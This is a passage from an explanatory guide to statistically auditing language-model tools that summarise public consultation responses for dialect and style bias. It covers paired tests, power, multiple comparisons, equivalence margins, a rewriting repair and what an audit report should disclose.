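This corresponds to a p-value of 0.016, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if dialect made no difference. The exact version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities and gives 0.024. A compromise called mid-p subtracts the probability of the observed split from that and gives 0.017.

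*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared these methods in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. The exact test was too conservative. The simple test exceeded its intended 5% false alarm rate in 29% of scenarios, though never by much. The mid-p version never exceeded 5% and was almost as good as the simple test at finding real differences, so it is a sensible default.

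The auditor should also report an interval for the size of the gap:

gap ± 1.96 × √(losses + gains − (losses − gains)² / sets) / sets

The estimated penalty for dialect is 7 points, plus or minus 5.6, so the data are consistent with anything from a minor fault (1.4 points) to a serious one (12.6 points).

Suppose the light paraphrase loses the claim in 13 sets and gains it in 12. That is a net loss of 0.5 points, with an interval from a loss of 5.4 to a gain of 4.4, and mid-p is 0.85. These results give no sign that light rewording in standard English lowers inclusion.

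The auditor should compare dialect and the paraphrase directly, because a significant result for dialect and a non-significant one for the paraphrase do not prove that the two differ. Suppose 25 claims appear only with the paraphrase and 12 only with dialect. The gap is 6.5 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 12.4 and a mid-p value of 0.034. This is reasonable evidence that dialect does more harm than the paraphrase, though the difference could be small.

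### How many opinions the audit needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. Auditors commonly aim for 80%. The formula in Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of pairs required, using the normal 5% significance threshold:

opinions needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (discordant share − gap²) / gap²

In the night-bus test, 34 of 200 sets, or 17%, were discordant. To detect a gap of 5 points:

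7.85 × (0.17 − 0.05²) / 0.05² = 526

A common approximation leaves out the subtraction and gives 534, so the auditor needs about 530 opinions. With 200 opinions, the smallest gap the test would detect 80% of the time is about 8 points. The audit had a good chance of missing a true penalty of 5 points, and finding a significant gap of 7 took some luck. Significant results from small tests also tend to overestimate the true effect.

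| Gap to detect | 10% discordant | 17% discordant | 25% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 860 | 1,470 | 2,170 |
| 5 points | 310 | 530 | 780 |
| 10 points | 70 | 130 | 190 |

The auditor won't know the discordant share in advance but can estimate it from a pilot. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes how clinical trials can make this estimate partway through without learning which treatment is ahead. In a consultation audit, a colleague could report that 9 of the first 50 pairs were discordant, without saying how many were losses. The auditor can then adjust the number of opinions without being influenced by the result.

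Running each version several times and averaging the results can also increase power, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes for tests of language models. But this reduces only the random variation between runs, not the differences between opinions. Suppose random variation accounts for 0.12 of the 0.17 in the calculation. With five runs of each version, its contribution falls to 0.024, and the auditor needs about 230 opinions instead of 530. However, this takes about 1,150 runs per version instead of 530, so adding opinions is better unless writing and checking new versions is expensive.

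### Several comparisons and shared runs

An audit that tests four registers on five outcomes makes 20 comparisons. If none of the registers has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%. The auditor should therefore name one main comparison, such as the effect of dialect on inclusion, before seeing any output, and correct the others for the number of tests.

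Suppose instead that the auditor treats four registers as equally important and gets these mid-p values:

| Version | Losses and gains | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|
| D, dialect | 24 and 10 | 0.017 |
| S, short | 22 and 9 | 0.020 |
| L, learner errors | 18 and 12 | 0.28 |
| Long | 14 and 12 | 0.70 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.0125, and none is. Holm's method starts with the same threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it only if that one passes, so no result passes under Holm either. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the second-smallest p-value with 0.025, and both dialect and brevity pass.

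The methods give different results because Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false finding, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of findings that are false. Bonferroni and Holm are stricter, so they suit an audit that will be used to accuse a department of unequal treatment. Auditors looking for problems to investigate can reasonably use Benjamini–Hochberg. With the Bonferroni threshold for four tests, detecting a 5-point gap requires about 750 opinions.

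Auditors may also be tempted to draw conclusions from small subgroups. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, runs its main tests on results pooled across subjects and reports any group of fewer than 25 pairs as an insufficient sample. Under that rule, the night-bus auditor could test the 60 opinions about taxi fares, but not a theme that only 15 opinions mention.

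Power calculations also assume that the pairs are independent. Opinions that make the same claim may succeed or fail together, as may versions that the model processes in the same run. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (average group size − 1) × correlation within groups

If the 200 opinions make 20 claims, with ten opinions for each, and the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 200 pairs contain about as much information as 105 independent ones. The interval for the dialect penalty widens to between −0.8 and 14.8 points. Because it now includes zero, the evidence that dialect matters is no longer convincing. Kotawala gives an extreme example from a comparison of two language models, which needed 432 test questions when they were treated as independent but 13,621 after allowing for similarities among questions on the same subject.

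The auditor should also mix A and D runs throughout the day. If all the A versions run on Monday and all the D versions on Tuesday, an overnight update to the model could look like an effect of dialect.

### When the test finds no difference

Version L, which contains learner errors, lowered inclusion by 3 points, but the result was not significant. The 95% interval runs from a gain of 2.4 points to a loss of 8.4, so a substantial penalty for learner errors remains possible. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect.

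To show that an effect is small, the auditor has to decide beforehand what counts as small. This limit is the equivalence margin. The auditor can then claim equivalence if the whole 90% interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because the method uses two tests at the 5% level, one for each end. With a margin of 5 points either way:

| Version | Loss of inclusion | 90% interval | Conclusion |
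|---|---|---|---|
| Light paraphrase | 0.5 points | −3.6 to 4.6 | Equivalent to A |
| L, learner errors | 3 points | −1.5 to 7.5 | Inconclusive |
| D, dialect | 7 points | 2.3 to 11.7 | A penalty, but perhaps one below 5 points |

The margin should depend on the consequences. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, studies of back pain have used a margin of 9 mm on a 100 mm scale, because patients begin to feel slightly better with a change of that size. A council could ask officials how large a loss of mentions would change the order of the themes or turn "some respondents" into "a small number".

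An auditor who chooses the margin after seeing the results can always make it wide enough to cover the observed gap. Priest chose a margin of one percentage point for group gaps after seeing the held-out results and therefore calls it a descriptive benchmark. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), there were 16 eligible claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original, and none included a numerical margin set in advance.

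Singh's formula for planning such a test, assuming no true difference and 80% power, is:

opinions needed = (1.645 + 0.842)² × discordant share / margin²

If 17% of pairs are discordant, an audit needs about 420 opinions for a margin of 5 points and about 1,170 for a margin of 3 points. A council that wants to certify its tool as fair within 3 points needs a much larger audit than the night-bus one.

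Singh also recommends reporting the number of individual changes alongside the average. In one comparison of two compressed models, 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right, but the scores differed by less than one percentage point. Similarly, the light paraphrase barely affected average inclusion but changed the outcome for one opinion in eight.

Even a narrow interval around zero can mislead if the tool ignores the responses. A model that bases its summary on the council's proposal instead of the responses will treat A and D identically. Priest's positive controls compared complaints edited to add a bank error with complaints edited to blame the customer. The difference in remedies was 49 to 387 times as large as the biggest style gap in the same system, so general insensitivity did not cause the small style gaps.

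But those edits were very large, so they do not show that the audit would detect a small effect. The night-bus auditor can test this by deleting the target reason from 40 of the 200 A versions. Deleting it lowered inclusion by 30 points in the earlier example, so the average should fall by about 6 points. If the audit doesn't detect that change, it cannot reliably rule out a dialect penalty of the same size.

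### Rewriting every response into one style

If wording affects the result, a department could rewrite every response into plain standard English before analysing it. Priest tested this repair on 500 of the held-out complaints in all 36 styles. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each version in clear, neutral and polite English with events in chronological order, keeping every fact and the strength of every claim.

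The idea came from an analysis of GPT-4o-mini's gaps, in which vocabulary, grammar, politeness and similar features accounted for four to seven times as much as the content of the complaint. These features overlap, and the analysis does not prove that they caused the gaps, so the repair was also a test of that explanation. The table gives the average gap on a scale where no action is 0, a non-monetary remedy 1 and money 2:

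| System and gap | As written | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, college minus high school | +0.031 | +0.002 |
| GPT-4o-mini, high minus low status | +0.024 | +0.003 |
| Jev, old minus young | +0.015 | −0.012 |
| Jev, college minus high school | +0.008 | −0.007 |

For GPT-4o-mini, the education gap fell by 94% and the status gap by 87%. The reductions were smaller for decisions about money, where the education gap fell by 78%, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points, and the status gap by 48%, from 0.80 to 0.42. A same-day check on 100 complaints was too small to confirm the reductions.

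In Jev, the repair reversed the age and education gaps. A department that bought the repair because it worked with one model could therefore create a new bias in another. Rewriting each opinion in three standard styles and averaging the results brought Jev's gaps close to zero but tripled the cost.

The repair also did not clearly make individual decisions more stable. Two versions of a complaint still differ after rewriting, and each rewrite introduces new incidental differences in wording. With a majority vote across the three styles, GPT-4o-mini still made different decisions about money for 3.6% of pairs, compared with 4.1% without the repair.

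Both systems remained about as sensitive as before to the facts in the positive controls. But in the separate fact audit, at least one of the two auditing models flagged a material change in 6.5% of the standardised texts. The rewriting removed nearly all of the difference in grammar between styles but left much of the difference in vocabulary.

For the night bus, the auditor should run every version through the rewriting step and repeat the audit, including the positive controls. The gap can close because the rewriting made the tool worse at handling standard English. For example, if inclusion was 120 of 200 for A and 106 for D before the repair, and is 107 for A and 106 for D afterwards, the gap has fallen from 7 points to 0.5 only because A is included less often. The auditor should also test the change in the gap directly, because a significant gap before the repair and a non-significant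 one after it could differ by chance.

### What respondents lose

Rewriting removes the respondents' own words. Priest found the standardised complaints more formal and less emotional, and warns that distress can signal vulnerability. An organisation could also end up describing a complaint in terms the customer never chose.

The loss matters more in a consultation. People reply partly to tell the government how strongly they feel, and some Scottish residents may write in dialect because it is their language. Translating "cannae afford" into "have difficulty affording" would make the objection milder, and a council that published the result as a quotation would misrepresent the writer.

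The case for rewriting is strongest in theme mapping, where the output is a label and no one reads the rewritten text. Even there, the department should keep the original as the official record, show it to reviewers and quote only from it. A cautious design would map both versions and send the response to a person when the themes differ. That would take more work, but the result would no longer depend on the rewritten text alone.

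For summaries, the department should ask respondents before replacing their words. Correcting the specific fault may be better than rewriting everything. For example, if the audit shows that the tool misses "cannae" and "dinnae", developers could add those words to its instructions and test it again.

### What the audit report must disclose

Readers can judge the result only if they have enough detail to check it. Priest's record, a good example, lists five sets of hypotheses and two amendments with the time of each, labels every analysis as planned or added later, and gives a reason for each departure from the plan.

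| Subject | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Tool | Models, versions, prompts, settings, hosting service and dates of the runs |
| Opinions | How the auditor chose them, how many there were, and how many distinct claims they made |
| Versions | Who or what wrote them, how realistic speakers found them, and how many the auditor repaired or excluded |
| Plan | The main comparison, the equivalence margin and the number of opinions, all with the date the auditor set them |
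| Controls | Results for repeated text, both kinds of paraphrase, shuffled input and positive controls |
| Results | Losses and gains separately, the average gap, its interval and the p-value |
| Other tests | Every comparison the auditor made, including those that found nothing, and the correction for multiple tests |
| Dependence | Which opinions shared a claim, a batch or a run, and how the analysis allowed for it |
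| Human review | Whether the results come from before or after officials corrected the output |
| Repair | Gaps, accuracy and individual changes before and after, and what happens to the original responses |
| Independence | Who paid for the audit, who ran it and whether the department could change the report |

The auditor should also publish the outcome for each opinion and version, so that others can recalculate the result. Singh recommends the same for tests of compressed models. In a consultation, the table can identify each opinion by number instead of including its text, which protects residents who did not agree to publication. The auditor can release the text of the versions if the people who wrote the originals have consented, or if the seed opinions are invented.
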